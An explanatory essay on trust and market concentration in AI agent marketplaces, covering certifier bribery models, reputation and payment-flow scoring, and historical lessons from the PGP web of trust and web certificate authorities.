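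Rising prices can have the same effect if buyers care about price. AI-Work's standard scoring rule weights reputation at 0.6 and price at 0.4, so an agent with a reputation of 0.6 can match one with 0.9 by charging about 46 per cent less. The language model with the largest market share also bid lowest, and its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the posted budget. On a two-cent query, however, a 46 per cent discount saves less than a cent, and the furniture company's purchasing agent would be sensible to ignore it.

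Buyers can also spread trade by returning to sellers they know. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which AI agents hire each other, the agents formed recurring partnerships and the trading network became less concentrated over time. The agents' own experience with sellers seems to have partly offset the advantage of general popularity.

### Why an honest certifier may need a large market

Buyers who cannot judge sellers can rely on a certifier, but the certifier may take bribes. Strausz (2004) argues in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that a certifier stays honest only if it has enough future business to lose. A large certifier has more to lose, so the need for honest certification favours concentration.

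In his model, a new producer arrives in each period with one product. Its quality, between 0 and 1, is what buyers would pay if they knew it, but they discover it only after use. Without certification, they pay the average, 0.5. A certifier can test the product at cost c and charges a fee p. Products of quality 2p or higher are worth certifying, so a fraction 1 − 2p of producers pay the fee, and the remaining products sell for p. The producer of a bad product would therefore pay a bribe of up to 1 − p for a certificate of perfect quality. The certifier values each unit of the bribe at λ, which is less than 1 if the bribe has to be paid indirectly. Buyers who discover a false certificate never trust that certifier again.

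Honesty pays when

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

where δ is the weight the certifier gives to the next period's income relative to this period's. The left side is the present value of all future honest profits, and the right side is the value of the largest bribe.

Suppose testing is free, the certifier keeps the whole bribe, the fee is 0.25 and δ is 0.9. A single certifier's future profits are then worth 1.125, more than the bribe of 0.75, so it stays honest. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has future profits worth only 0.56 and does better by taking the bribe. A higher fee can help, and Strausz shows that honesty sometimes requires a fee above the one a monopolist would otherwise choose. But with δ at 0.9, no fee keeps two equal certifiers honest. The formula gives the following limits at the fee most favourable to honesty.

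| Weight on the next period, δ | Most equal-sized certifiers that can all stay honest |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | None |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 16 |

Certifiers can therefore stay honest without a monopoly if they are patient enough. In Strausz's model, price competition leads to monopoly. Certifiers undercut each other down to the lowest fee at which any certifier could stay honest, and at that fee a certifier can resist bribes only if it serves the whole market. This makes certification a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several.

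The same reasoning explains why producers use certifiers. Suppose ten producers take turns to sell, and each could vouch for its own products. Each would wait ten periods between sales, so it would have less to lose from lying than a certifier that serves all ten. If testing is free and the certifier receives the full value of any bribe, it can stay honest when δ is at least about 0.85, whereas the producers need about 0.96. A producer that sells in every period needs only 0.67, so it doesn't need a certifier. This suggests that busy agent services may be able to rely on their own reputations, while occasional sellers need someone to vouch for them.

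In the model, buyers always discover a false certificate after using the product, and all later buyers know about it. A period is the time between one product and the next, which could be a few seconds for a certifier of software agents. That would put δ very close to 1, and at 0.999 the formula allows 171 honest certifiers. But the furniture company might not find out for months, if ever, that its shipping records were wrong. If buyers took a year to notice false certificates, a certifier could collect bribes all year. Its patience from one year to the next would then matter more than from one job to the next, and there would again be room for only a few honest certifiers.

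The model also assumes that each producer appears only once, so no producer can threaten to take its future business to another certifier. An operator with thousands of agent services could make that threat, and a large certifier would have good reason to take it seriously. Strausz cites the accounting firm Andersen, which falsely certified the accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly in return for other lucrative work. Andersen's clients left afterwards, as the model predicts, but the risk of losing them had not prevented the false certification.

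Price competition leads to monopoly only if two further assumptions hold. First, buyers must be able to see the certifiers' fees and must trust whichever certifier charges the lowest fee compatible with honesty. Second, each producer must use only one certifier. If every producer bought certificates from two, each certifier would have the whole market's business to lose, although producers would pay twice. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise certificates limit the bribes a certifier can obtain, though they may also reduce its profits. With smaller bribes to resist, a certifier could stay honest with a smaller share of the market.

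### When buyers and sellers gather at one registry

Registries also have a feedback loop, because buyers search where most sellers are listed and sellers list where most buyers search. Economists call this a network effect. *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes* uses the urn model with an exponent above 1 to represent this general kind of positive feedback, in which a few companies compete until one gains a noticeable lead.

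Suppose one registry lists 600 data sellers and another lists 400 different ones. A buyer that uses only one registry will probably choose the larger, so the next seller will want to list there too. If buyers search both, a new seller can list on the smaller registry without losing customers. Searching several directories is tedious for people but quick for software. The network effect that favors the larger registry should therefore be weaker for agents than for human shoppers, as long as registries let outside software search them and do not charge much for it.

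Ratings are harder to combine than listings. If a registry keeps its ratings private, a seller with 2,000 good ratings there looks like a newcomer on any other registry, so the seller has a reason to stay. Public feedback, as in ERC-8004, lets a rival registry or scoring service start from the same evidence. The purchasing agent must still decide what to do when two scores disagree. If it always follows the more popular service, it gains little from consulting both.

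## The case that concentration depends on design

The arguments for inevitability mostly rest on rules that designers could have written differently, such as restarting scores anywhere in the market, sorting sellers by past sales, or using only one certifier per producer. People who think concentration depends on design accept the results behind these arguments and agree that a new buyer needs some trust anchor. But they deny that agent markets have to adopt these rules or that all buyers have to share one anchor.

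The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work based on this view. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) argues that two agents trading today would probably both go through a platform that controls identity, rules and fees. With shared security protocols, they could deal directly, which would support "a pluralistic and distributed topology of AI systems". The programme's director, Alex Obadia, discussed the idea in Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026). *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) makes a similar objection to SAGA, a security system in which one trusted provider enforces the rules. SAGA works well inside a single organisation, but participants in an open network would first have to trust that provider.

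### Five rating rules in one market

If the design view is right, changing only the rating rule should change how concentrated a market becomes. Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, tested this in a simulation with 2,000 sellers, 2,000 buyers and 120 monthly rounds. Sellers chose among four strategies, such as competing on price or quality, and buyers chose among three. Both learned from their results. The researchers ran the market under five reputation rules and once with no reputation system.

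| Rule | What raises a seller's score | Income of sellers and platform | Gini of seller revenue | Average data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Many purchases, especially by well-connected buyers | Highest | Highest | Lowest |
| PowerTrust | Good reviews, with extra weight for the top 1% of buyers | In between | Notably lower | In between |
| PeerTrust | Good recent reviews from credible buyers of good data | In between | Notably lower | In between |
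| Time-decay | Good recent reviews | In between | Lower than PageRank | In between |
| Bayesian-beta | Good reviews, once there are enough of them | In between | Lower than PageRank | In between |
| No reputation system | Nothing | Lowest | Lower than PageRank | Highest |

PageRank produced the most unequal revenue. The simulated version counts purchases and ignores what buyers thought of them, so it works much like the urn model, in which sales attract more sales. Yamamoto and Hayashi also built a hybrid of PeerTrust and Bayesian-beta that limits how much one frequent reviewer can affect a seller's score. The hybrid produced less concentration than PeerTrust.

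PowerTrust spreads revenue among sellers by giving about 20 of the 2,000 buyers more influence. A market can therefore look more open among sellers because influence has become more concentrated among raters, which a Gini coefficient for sellers doesn't measure.

The simulation is good evidence that the rule matters but weak evidence about how much. Its income measure, which the researchers call welfare, leaves out benefits to buyers. Buyers in the model can see the quality of the data before they pay, which the furniture company's purchasing agent can't do. Their ability to see quality also explains why it was highest without a reputation system. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences from the behaviour of 500 users of Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and treated votes for a dataset as purchases. They didn't test other parameter values or include dishonest participants.

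### Scores that start from the buyer

Personalised trust is the most direct way to avoid a shared anchor. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) notes that BarterCast, a reputation system in the file-sharing program Tribler, scored members by how much trust could flow to them from each observer.

Ramji and colleagues do something similar with x402 payments. Suppose the purchasing agent has now spent $4 with a customs-data service. Two other customers of that service have also bought from a seller of shipping records. One paid each business $8, and the other paid each $1. Trust flows from the agent to the customs service, on to the two customers, and from them to the seller. No link can carry more trust than the amount paid on it, and the seller's score is the most trust that can reach it from the agent.

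The strict version gives a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the agent's own $4. A second version lets each fellow customer draw on the full $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third multiplies the $4 by the number of fellow customers who used the seller and lets them share the total, which gives 8.

If a dishonest seller invents a thousand customers who all pay it, its score stays at zero, because no route leads from the agent to any of them. To create a route, the invented customers must first buy from the customs service, and the seller doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't score above m in any of the three versions, however many identities it creates.

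*AgentValve* applies the same limit to a whole group of attackers. If honest agents extend two links of 10 each to the group, at most 20 can flow into it, even if its members give each other links of 1,000. Each payment reserves part of this capacity. A good or neutral review releases that part and a bad review uses it up, so honest buyers never have more than 20 at risk in the group at once.

Ramji and colleagues tested how well the payment scores work by checking which new provider each of 813 buyers tried next. They also calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put its own seller first, or in the top 25, on all 813 lists.

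| Ranking | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Flow, separate | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Flow, shared total | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The best flow version predicts buyers' choices about as well as a simple count of fellow customers, but is more expensive to cheat. Cheating it costs $8,259, which is 23 times as much as cheating the simple count and a fifth of everything the 813 buyers had spent. Targeting a single rich buyer is cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291.

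It is less clear that these scores would spread business among more sellers. The strict version, which limits the effect of popularity most, left 78 per cent of buyers with ties among several sellers. The two accurate versions add up fellow customers, so a seller's popularity still affects its score, but only its popularity among buyers with similar habits. Ramji and colleagues measured how much the scores cost to manipulate and how well they predict what buyers do, but nobody has yet measured concentration in a market where buyers follow the scores.

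The guarantee has gaps too. The proof assumes that no honest fellow customer has ever paid the attacker, so it doesn't cover a seller that earns some real customers first and cheats later. *MeritRank* (2022) points out that an attacker can create many identities that each receive the same flow score, so after paying for one good score, it could fill much of a shortlist with copies. *AgentValve* closes this gap, since payments to all the copies use up the same capacity, but approving a payment costs 4 to 21 cents, two to ten times the price of the shipping query. The system also starts from a set of "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes to be honest, which brings back a shared anchor.

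### Ratings that leave room for newcomers

Publishing every review can keep new sellers out. Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, models a market where sellers pay to enter, can serve a limited number of customers, and don't know at first whether they are good. Prices stay fixed. Buyers use ratings to choose a seller and may go unserved if too many others choose the same one. Sellers above a certain rating are always fully booked, while those below it get only the few buyers who choose at random.

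A newcomer in this market wants reviews quickly, because it has no income to lose and a run of good reviews could bring it all the customers it can serve. A fully booked seller can gain nothing from another review and might lose its place, yet it gets most of the reviews. Vellodi considers policies that use a seller's current rating to set what share of its new reviews to count. The best of these policies counts every review until the seller's rating reaches a threshold, then stops counting. The seller keeps its rating, and its customers, for as long as it stays in business. This "tenure" makes entry more attractive, so more sellers enter and fewer buyers go unserved.

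The drawback is that some bad sellers also get tenure. A rating in this model is the probability that a seller is good. If tenure begins at 80 per cent, one tenured seller in five is bad and goes on selling. A threshold of 95 per cent would cut that to one in twenty, but newcomers would wait longer for a steady income and fewer would pay to enter.

Tenure helps buyers by adding capacity, so it could be useful for software audits but would do little for a database that can answer everyone. Sellers in the model never change, but the owner of a tenured agent could switch it to cheaper software without affecting its frozen rating. Newcomers depend entirely on buyers who choose at random, and in an open registry those buyers would often pick fake sellers.

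Vellodi finds that full transparency is best if prices can adjust. But low introductory prices make ratings less informative when buyers rate value for money. *Harvesting Ratings* models a bad newcomer that charges little, collects good ratings and profits from them later. Buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a discount, so good newcomers have less reason to enter. Making it easier to leave a rating makes this worse, because it produces more ratings that each carry less information.

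### Portable records and several scorers

Public feedback, as in ERC-8004, lets sellers take their records elsewhere and lets buyers compare scorers. The purchasing agent could consult three scorers and buy only if at least two approve. If each scorer wrongly approves one bad seller in ten, independently of the others, at least two will approve a bad seller about 3 per cent of the time. But if all three read the same fake reviews, their mistakes won't be independent, and the figure could stay close to 10 per cent.

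The common record is also a point of concentration. De Rossi and colleagues describe the registries as "per-chain singletons", meaning one of each per blockchain. Competing scorers on a chain therefore all depend on a single store of feedback, though that store has less power than a rating agency because it doesn't judge anyone. Public records also reduce privacy, as Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. A rival could learn from the furniture company's feedback that the company had been looking into a timber supplier in Vietnam.

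Portability can even help a leading seller, which can bring its long record into each new market and start ahead. The separate reputation cards that Chishti and Oyinloye propose would limit this advantage. In their example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs, 92 per cent of them successfully, and ten security audits that only automated scanners have checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits, and expert reviewers passed 85 per cent of the audits. A system with one overall score would probably give a critical audit to the first agent, while separate records weighted by how strict the checks were favour the newer one.

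Splitting records leaves less evidence in each. Thirty audits pin down the second agent's success rate only to within about 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 500 jobs. An agent also becomes a newcomer whenever it tries a new kind of work. Chishti and Oyinloye suggest that newcomers could put up larger deposits, begin with restricted jobs or complete demonstration tasks, but they haven't tested which works best.

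### Evidence in place of reputation

A buyer that can check the work or recover its losses has less need for a seller's track record. Hu and Rong compare six ways for agents to establish trust, including signed credentials, which they call "briefs". The table below lists all six and adds a last column showing where reliance could concentrate under each.

| Method | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness | Possible hub |
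|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | It may be false | The directory that lists it |
| Brief | A credential signed by a third party | It can lag behind behaviour | A few popular issuers |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier customers | Slow to build, open to fake reviews | Top sellers and popular scorers |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence or secure hardware | Costly, and only some tasks allow it | Makers of the hardware or proof software |
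| Stake | A deposit the agent can lose | Someone must decide who is at fault | Judges and wealthy sellers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It restricts useful work as well | Whoever runs the controls |

Hu and Rong conclude that none of these mechanisms is enough alone. They would accept claims and credentials for harmless tasks but require proofs and deposits as the possible harm grows. Buyers could use reputation to help rank agents, but never to exempt them from a safety check. If buyers followed this advice, a high score would bring a seller less business than it does now, and the feedback loop would weaken. The purchasing agent would have to judge the possible harm by the timber order, because a two-cent query looks harmless if judged by its price.

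A deposit proportional to the harm could be large. If bad shipping records could cost a buyer $40,000, a seller serving 500 such buyers at once would need to lock up $20 million. Hu and Rong warn that high deposits favour rich participants and could centralise the market.

Escrow, which holds the buyer's payment until the work is accepted, can be combined with deposits and an automatic check. A developer described one such system, AgentChain, in the online discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues. The buyer puts the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up a deposit and returns a result, which anyone can challenge during a fixed period. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation in each round, so 11 rounds are enough to find one disputed step among four billion. A program checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This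 method can verify a computation but not a physical event, such as whether a ship left port with the timber.

The purchasing agent could learn something about that by asking test questions. The furniture company knows when its own past shipments sailed, so the agent could ask each of the eleven sellers about 20 of them, for $4.40 in total. A seller whose records are wrong a fifth of the time would get all 20 right only about once in a hundred attempts. This requires no reviewer or certifier. A dishonest seller might answer carefully only until it has won the customer, so the agent would need to keep mixing test questions in with real ones.

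Researchers are also trying to prove facts about the physical world. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a case similar to the timber purchase, in which a manufacturer's agent is checking a new supplier's claims about its production, emissions and finances, but the records behind them are confidential. CCTI wants to bind such records to their sources and let the supplier prove statements about them without revealing them. If this worked, the timber supplier could prove how much it ships, and the furniture company might not need to buy shipping records. CCTI calls the usefulness of such proofs for agents a hypothesis.

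The grant is part of a larger programme, for which ARIA's *Scaling Trust* gives a total of nearly £50 million. *Scaling Trust* also describes an Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, with a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA is also funding basic research and open-source tools. The tools should let an agent work out its user's security needs, agree on rules with other agents, find a protocol that enforces them, and report back in a form the user can check. Much of this is still to come, and ARIA acknowledges that the cryptography isn't yet practical for many uses and that secure hardware is practical but gives weaker guarantees.

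### When the checking tools become hubs

Critics can reply that these methods only move the concentration. Buyers who stop relying on a famous seller may all come to rely on the same scoring service, proof software or test suite. For example, AP2, a payments protocol from Google, PayPal and others, uses cryptographic signatures to prove what a user authorised, but it began with a curated list of approved participants, which Hu and Rong warn may concentrate power in the platforms.

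Tools can become hubs, as the objection says, but some hubs can do much less harm than others. In *AgentValve*, services called pathfinders search for a route of trust between buyer and seller, and a program on the blockchain then checks the route. Even if every buyer used the same pathfinder, its operator couldn't get a payment approved without enough trust behind it. The operator could refuse to find routes to a rival, but anyone can run another pathfinder. A scoring service's operator is similarly limited if the service uses public records and a published formula. Others can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly raise a friend's score, as the operator of a private rating platform could.

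This protection works only if somebody checks the proofs, and few buyers would bother when only two cents are at stake. It also fails if everyone checks with the same faulty software, since every copy will accept the same false proof. Proofs about the physical world still need a trusted source of data. If most timber suppliers prove their shipments with data from one port-records company, that company is a trust hub however good the cryptography is.

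Test suites raise a different problem: the author of a popular public suite decides what counts as good work, and sellers can tune their agents to pass it. Chishti and Oyinloye recommend generating new tasks for this reason. They also note that there is no standard machine-readable way to describe what a check covers and how strict it is. Whoever writes that standard will influence every score that uses it. The furniture company can avoid a shared suite by using its own shipping history, but a company buying timber for the first time has no history to use.

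New buyers are therefore likely to begin with a default, but whether they keep relying on it depends more on design. If the software keeps using a fixed list, buyers never come to rely less on the list's author. With Ramji and colleagues' payment scores, a single purchase is enough to start a personal ranking, and the default matters less as buyers gain experience.

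## What happened to the PGP web of trust and to certificate authorities

People have been trying both designs on the internet for about thirty years. Users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program, vouch for each other's identities without any central authority. Websites get certificates from authorities that browsers accept in advance. In both cases a stranger presents a cryptographic key, and someone has to decide whether it belongs to the person or organisation it names. PGP's method never spread as widely as the web's. If it had, we would know that shared authorities are unnecessary. But PGP had other problems, so its limited spread doesn't show that such authorities are needed.

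### How PGP users vouch for each other

Suppose the furniture company's lawyer wants to send a confidential draft contract to a lawyer in Hanoi. She needs his public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only he can read. She can download a key with his name on it from a public directory called a key server, but anyone can upload a key there under any name. If she encrypts the contract with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it.

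PGP deals with this through key signing. People who have checked that a key belongs to the person it names, often by meeting them and looking at a passport, add their digital signature to it. If the company's lawyer has signed a colleague's key, the colleague has signed a professor's, and the professor has signed the Hanoi lawyer's, a chain of signatures leads from her key to his.

She also has to decide whether the colleague and the professor check identities carefully. PGP's term for someone she relies on to do this is "trusted introducer". She records these judgements privately on her own computer. By default GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, accepts a key if either one fully trusted introducer or three partly trusted ones have signed it, and the chain leading to it is no longer than five keys. Trust is personalised, and each user is her own trust anchor. Authorities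 can take part only as ordinary users.

False identities have little influence in such a system. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues point out in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* that signatures from invented people don't count unless the lawyer herself marks those people as trusted. But she has to make many such judgements by hand.

According to McBurnett's *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, a signature usually means that the signer is confident a key matches an e-mail address, not that the signer has confidence in the person who owns it.

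### A connected set of 45,000 keys

Two people can check each other's keys only if chains of signatures run between them in both directions. The largest group of keys in which every pair is linked this way is called the strongly connected set, or strong set. McBurnett counted 2,047 keys in it in 1996 and 3,100 in December 1997, though part of the increase came from a fuller copy of the directory. The set kept growing, but the number of published keys grew faster.

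| Date | Keys on the servers | Keys in the strong set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 57,582 | 3,100 | 5.4% |
| December 2009 | 2,725,504 | 44,952 | 1.6% |
| March 2015 | About 3.8 million | 59,466 | 1.6% |

The 2009 figures come from Ulrich and colleagues, who downloaded the contents of the key servers and mapped who had signed whose keys. Most owners had only uploaded a key. Only 325,410 keys were valid and had a valid signature linking them to another key. Members of the strong set could also check about 92,000 keys outside it, but the owners of those keys couldn't check theirs. Any of these owners could have joined the set by exchanging signatures with one member.

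Even inside the set, many keys were too far apart for GnuPG, which allows chains of at most five links. The average chain had about six. Within five links, three-quarters of members could reach at most 30,500 other keys, and the best-placed member could reach 40,100. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't see which introducers each user trusted.

Members had received about nine signatures on average, but most had only one or two, while a few had hundreds. Three organisations in the set ran something like certificate authorities: the German publisher Heise, the volunteer group CAcert and the German research network DFN. Together they had signed about 4,200 keys in the set, accounting for roughly 1 per cent of its signatures. Ulrich and colleagues tested how much the set depended on its busiest members by deleting keys and measuring what stayed connected.

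| Keys deleted | Size of the strong set afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 44,952 |
| The three authorities | 42,455 |
| The 240 best-connected keys | About 40,000 |
| The 5,000 or so best-connected keys | About half |
| A further 2,500 | About one-ninth |
| 14,000 keys at random | About half |

To halve the set, an attacker would have to remove about a ninth of its members, starting with the best connected. Guardiola, Guimerà and colleagues, in *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks*, had found in data from 2001 that the set broke up faster under such an attack than a random network with the same numbers of signatures would. But the smaller groups around it kept their average size until the set itself was gone. So the well-connected keys mattered, but the web did not depend on any handful of them. On a small scale, PGP is a counterexample to the strictest version of the inevitability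 claim, because anyone could join, false identities gained little, and no hub was indispensable.

Spreading trust did not make it safe, however. By March 2015 many old keys had become weak enough to break. An attacker could crack a 512-bit key in about ten hours for around $100 of rented computing power, then sign fake keys in the owner's name. Those signatures would fool users who trusted the chain leading to that owner. With the usual five-key limit on chains, about 70 per cent of the strong set would have exposed a user to this kind of forgery. A limit of four would have cut the figure to 37 per cent, and a limit of three to 8 per cent, but shorter chains also reach fewer people. The 70 per cent is a worst case, because the attacker would have to break every weak key, get the forgery to the victim through a key server or an intercepted connection, and rely on the victim to trust everyone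 along the chain.

### Debian's curated version

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, found a way to deal with weak keys. Its developers can upload software without supervision, and millions of computers will install it, so the project needs to know who they are. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* (Wolf and Quiroga, 2018) describes how Debian combines personal signatures with a central list. Developers check each other's identities, often at the project's yearly conference, and a small team maintains the list of about 1,500 keys that Debian's systems accept.

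In 2009 nearly 90 per cent of the keys on the list were of a length experts no longer considered safe. Years of reminders had limited effect. In July 2014 the project set a deadline, and in January 2015 the team removed the remaining short keys, which cut off 252 developers, about a quarter of the project. Wolf and Quiroga believe most of them had already drifted away. Nobody could have set such a deadline for the open web of trust, where weak keys with signatures from the strong set were still in circulation two months later.

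The change of keys also showed how much a web of this size depends on its hubs, the developers with the most signatures. They were among the first to switch, and they exchanged new signatures with active colleagues but not with people who had lost touch. The network gradually split into two loosely linked clusters.

The members of a list don't necessarily check identities properly. In 2006 a well-known developer brought an official-looking identity document from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state, to the conference's signing session. More than 150 participants stood in two lines and checked everyone in turn. Wolf and Quiroga conclude that when everybody checks everybody, each person takes only a quick look. Later conferences encouraged participants to talk to each other instead, which produced fewer but better signatures.

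### What was left after the 2019 attack

The open web of trust had a shared weak point in its directory. The main key servers copied each other's contents, deleted nothing, and let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key. In 2019 someone attached about 55,000 bogus signatures to the key of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a developer of PGP software, and more than twice as much junk to a colleague's. The attacker made real keys unusable without getting anyone to trust a false one. *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor's account of the attack, reports that GnuPG could no longer import his key in the usual way, and that checking one of his signatures on a piece of software could take 145 seconds instead of less than one.

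The defence was to stop distributing the signatures. GnuPG 2.2.17, released in July 2019, by default ignores other people's signatures on keys that come from key servers. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, had opened in June. It confirms that whoever uploads a key controls the e-mail address on it, returns one key per address, and leaves out other people's signatures unless the key's owner approves them. Its operators say they don't want it to act as a certification authority, but a user who simply accepts the key it returns relies on its check of the address.

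The best-known pool of old servers closed in 2021. Gallagher (2021), in *gpg*, explains that the pool was receiving requests to delete personal data under European privacy law and could not make its volunteer operators comply. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *recommendation for key servers* noted at the time that more and more programs had made the new server their default. About a dozen servers kept synchronising, using newer software, and domain owners can also publish their users' keys themselves. Still, many users who once looked up keys in a network of volunteers now do so through a single service.

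The web of trust is still used where people have a reason to maintain it. Schwartz (2019), in *pacman-key*, had to switch the web of trust back on for the package manager of Arch Linux, another free operating system, because the software needs it when a developer's key is missing from the system's own collection. Ryabitsev (2019), in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, quotes Teemu Likonen, who expected little harm from the new server's policy because the web of trust generally works only in tight communities that can share keys in other ways.

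### How a browser decides to trust a website

When the company's lawyer visits her bank's website, she doesn't have to decide whom to trust. The site sends a certificate that links a key to the bank's domain name. An intermediate authority has signed that certificate, and a root authority has signed the intermediate's. The browser follows the signatures up to the root and opens the page if that root is on the list that came with the browser or operating system.

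The browser checks only that the chain ends at a root it accepts, not normally whether the bank usually uses that authority. A dishonest or hacked authority can therefore issue a certificate for the bank's domain to someone else, and the browser will accept it. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single compromised root can impersonate nearly any site. A tiny authority that has never had a bank as a customer is as dangerous in this respect as the largest one, so market share doesn't measure how much harm an authority could do.

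### Who issues the certificates

Market shares do measure how many sites depend on each authority, and by any count sites depend on only a few authorities. Let's Encrypt, a free service, comes first in most rankings, but its lead varies with what is counted. The figures below count either certificates or websites. The first two rows come from public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue, as reported in Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis* and TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). The third comes from W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* (2025). The last two come from *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025), which collected certificates from about 232,000 popular domains in the EU and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China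 and South Africa).

| Unit | Source and date | Let's Encrypt | Top-three share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Unmitigated Risk, June 2025 | 46% | At least 67% | Above 2,400 |
| Certificates | TechnologyChecker, June 2026 | 55% | Above 68% | Above 3,100 |
| Websites | W3Techs, November 2025 | 64% | 94% | About 4,700 |
| Popular EU websites | Azevedo and colleagues, February 2025 | 41% | 70% | About 2,300 |
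| Popular BRICS websites | Azevedo and colleagues, February 2025 | 42% | 75% | About 2,450 |

Every row is above the 1,800 at which American merger reviewers call a market highly concentrated. But the rows aren't measuring quite the same thing. Let's Encrypt has many small sites among its customers, so its share is lower among popular ones. Counted by how often Firefox users actually rely on each authority, it falls to third place, behind Google and DigiCert, according to Unmitigated Risk. (Firefox has under 3 per cent of the browser market, so its users may not be typical.)

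Two of the sources also need care. TechnologyChecker's total of 4.55 billion certificates in 28 days would mean that Let's Encrypt issues nearly 90 million a day, about nine times what its operator reports. The total probably counts log entries, which outnumber certificates because authorities enter the same certificate in several logs. W3Techs doesn't list Google and puts GlobalSign second with 23 per cent. According to a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, *IdenTrust is № 1*, W3Techs has credited certificates to whichever organisation owns the root at the top of the chain, so Google's certificates may be counted under GlobalSign's name.

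### How free certificates changed the market

Before 2015 a site owner typically paid for a certificate and installed it by hand. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated the work. Software on the site's server requests a certificate, completes a test to prove it controls the domain, installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs the service, issued its first certificate in September 2015. ISRG (2025) reports that it was issuing a million a day by September 2018 and sometimes ten million a day by late 2025. Because certificates expire and get replaced, these daily counts don't show how many sites use the service. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts that number at more than 700 million. ISRG attributes its recent growth mainly to the growth of the web as a whole.

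The leaders of the old market lost their position quickly. An undated forum thread, *18 % of top ten million sites have a certificate from Sectigo*, records earlier W3Techs figures that put Comodo on 11 per cent of websites and Let's Encrypt on 4.5 per cent. By November 2025 Let's Encrypt was the new leader on 60 per cent, a larger share than the old leader had held. In the urn models a long lead is almost impossible to overturn, but those models leave out price, and a free rival can overturn one in a few years.

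Few visitors look at who issued a site's certificate, so Let's Encrypt didn't succeed through ratings. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) notes that hosting companies commonly arrange certificates for their customers' sites, so often the site's owner doesn't choose the issuer either. In Slovakia, the most concentrated country in the paper's data, three authorities served 97 per cent of websites. An agent market could concentrate in the same way if a few software suppliers choose a certifier for all their users.

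The same automation makes a large authority easier to replace. Let's Encrypt's method for requesting certificates is now an open standard, as APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) notes, and rivals such as Google and ZeroSSL also offer free, automated certificates. A site owner whose software supports several authorities may be able to switch by changing a setting. A market can therefore have a high HHI even though each customer can leave fairly easily. However, nobody knows how well other authorities would cope if 700 million sites left Let's Encrypt at once.

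### The lists that decide which authorities count

A certificate authority is useful only if browsers accept it, and a small number of root programmes decide which authorities are accepted. Ma and colleagues took the 200 most common browser and app versions in a sample of traffic from April 2021 and tried to trace the list of trusted authorities each one used. They could trace 77 per cent of them, and all of those lists came from Mozilla, Apple or Microsoft. Linux systems, Android and other software kept their own lists but copied them from Mozilla's, sometimes almost two years late. Mozilla warns that it doesn't promise to consider the needs of others who use its list.

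Mozilla's list accounted for 34 per cent of the versions, Apple's for 23 and Microsoft's for 20. Among the versions that could be traced, that gives an HHI of about 3,500, within the range for authorities in the table above. The figure is based on versions rather than people, and is out of date. When the data was collected, Google was moving Chrome, which has about two-thirds of the browser market, to its own list, though Apple doesn't allow this on iPhones.

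Root programmes have much more power than certificate authorities, even though their HHIs are similar. If a site's authority disappears, the site can switch to another. But an authority removed from Apple's list can't make iPhone users switch phones, and few site owners want a certificate that fails on every iPhone. Each major root programme therefore has something close to a veto over every authority, whatever the programme's market share. Adding a fourth programme may even make entry harder for a new authority, which would have to satisfy four programmes instead of three.

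Let's Encrypt got past this barrier with help from an established company, IdenTrust. Browsers didn't yet accept its root, but they did accept IdenTrust's, so IdenTrust signed for Let's Encrypt. ISRG writes that it could not have launched its publicly trusted service otherwise. Newcomers to an agent market might overcome a cold start the same way if an established certifier is willing to vouch for them.

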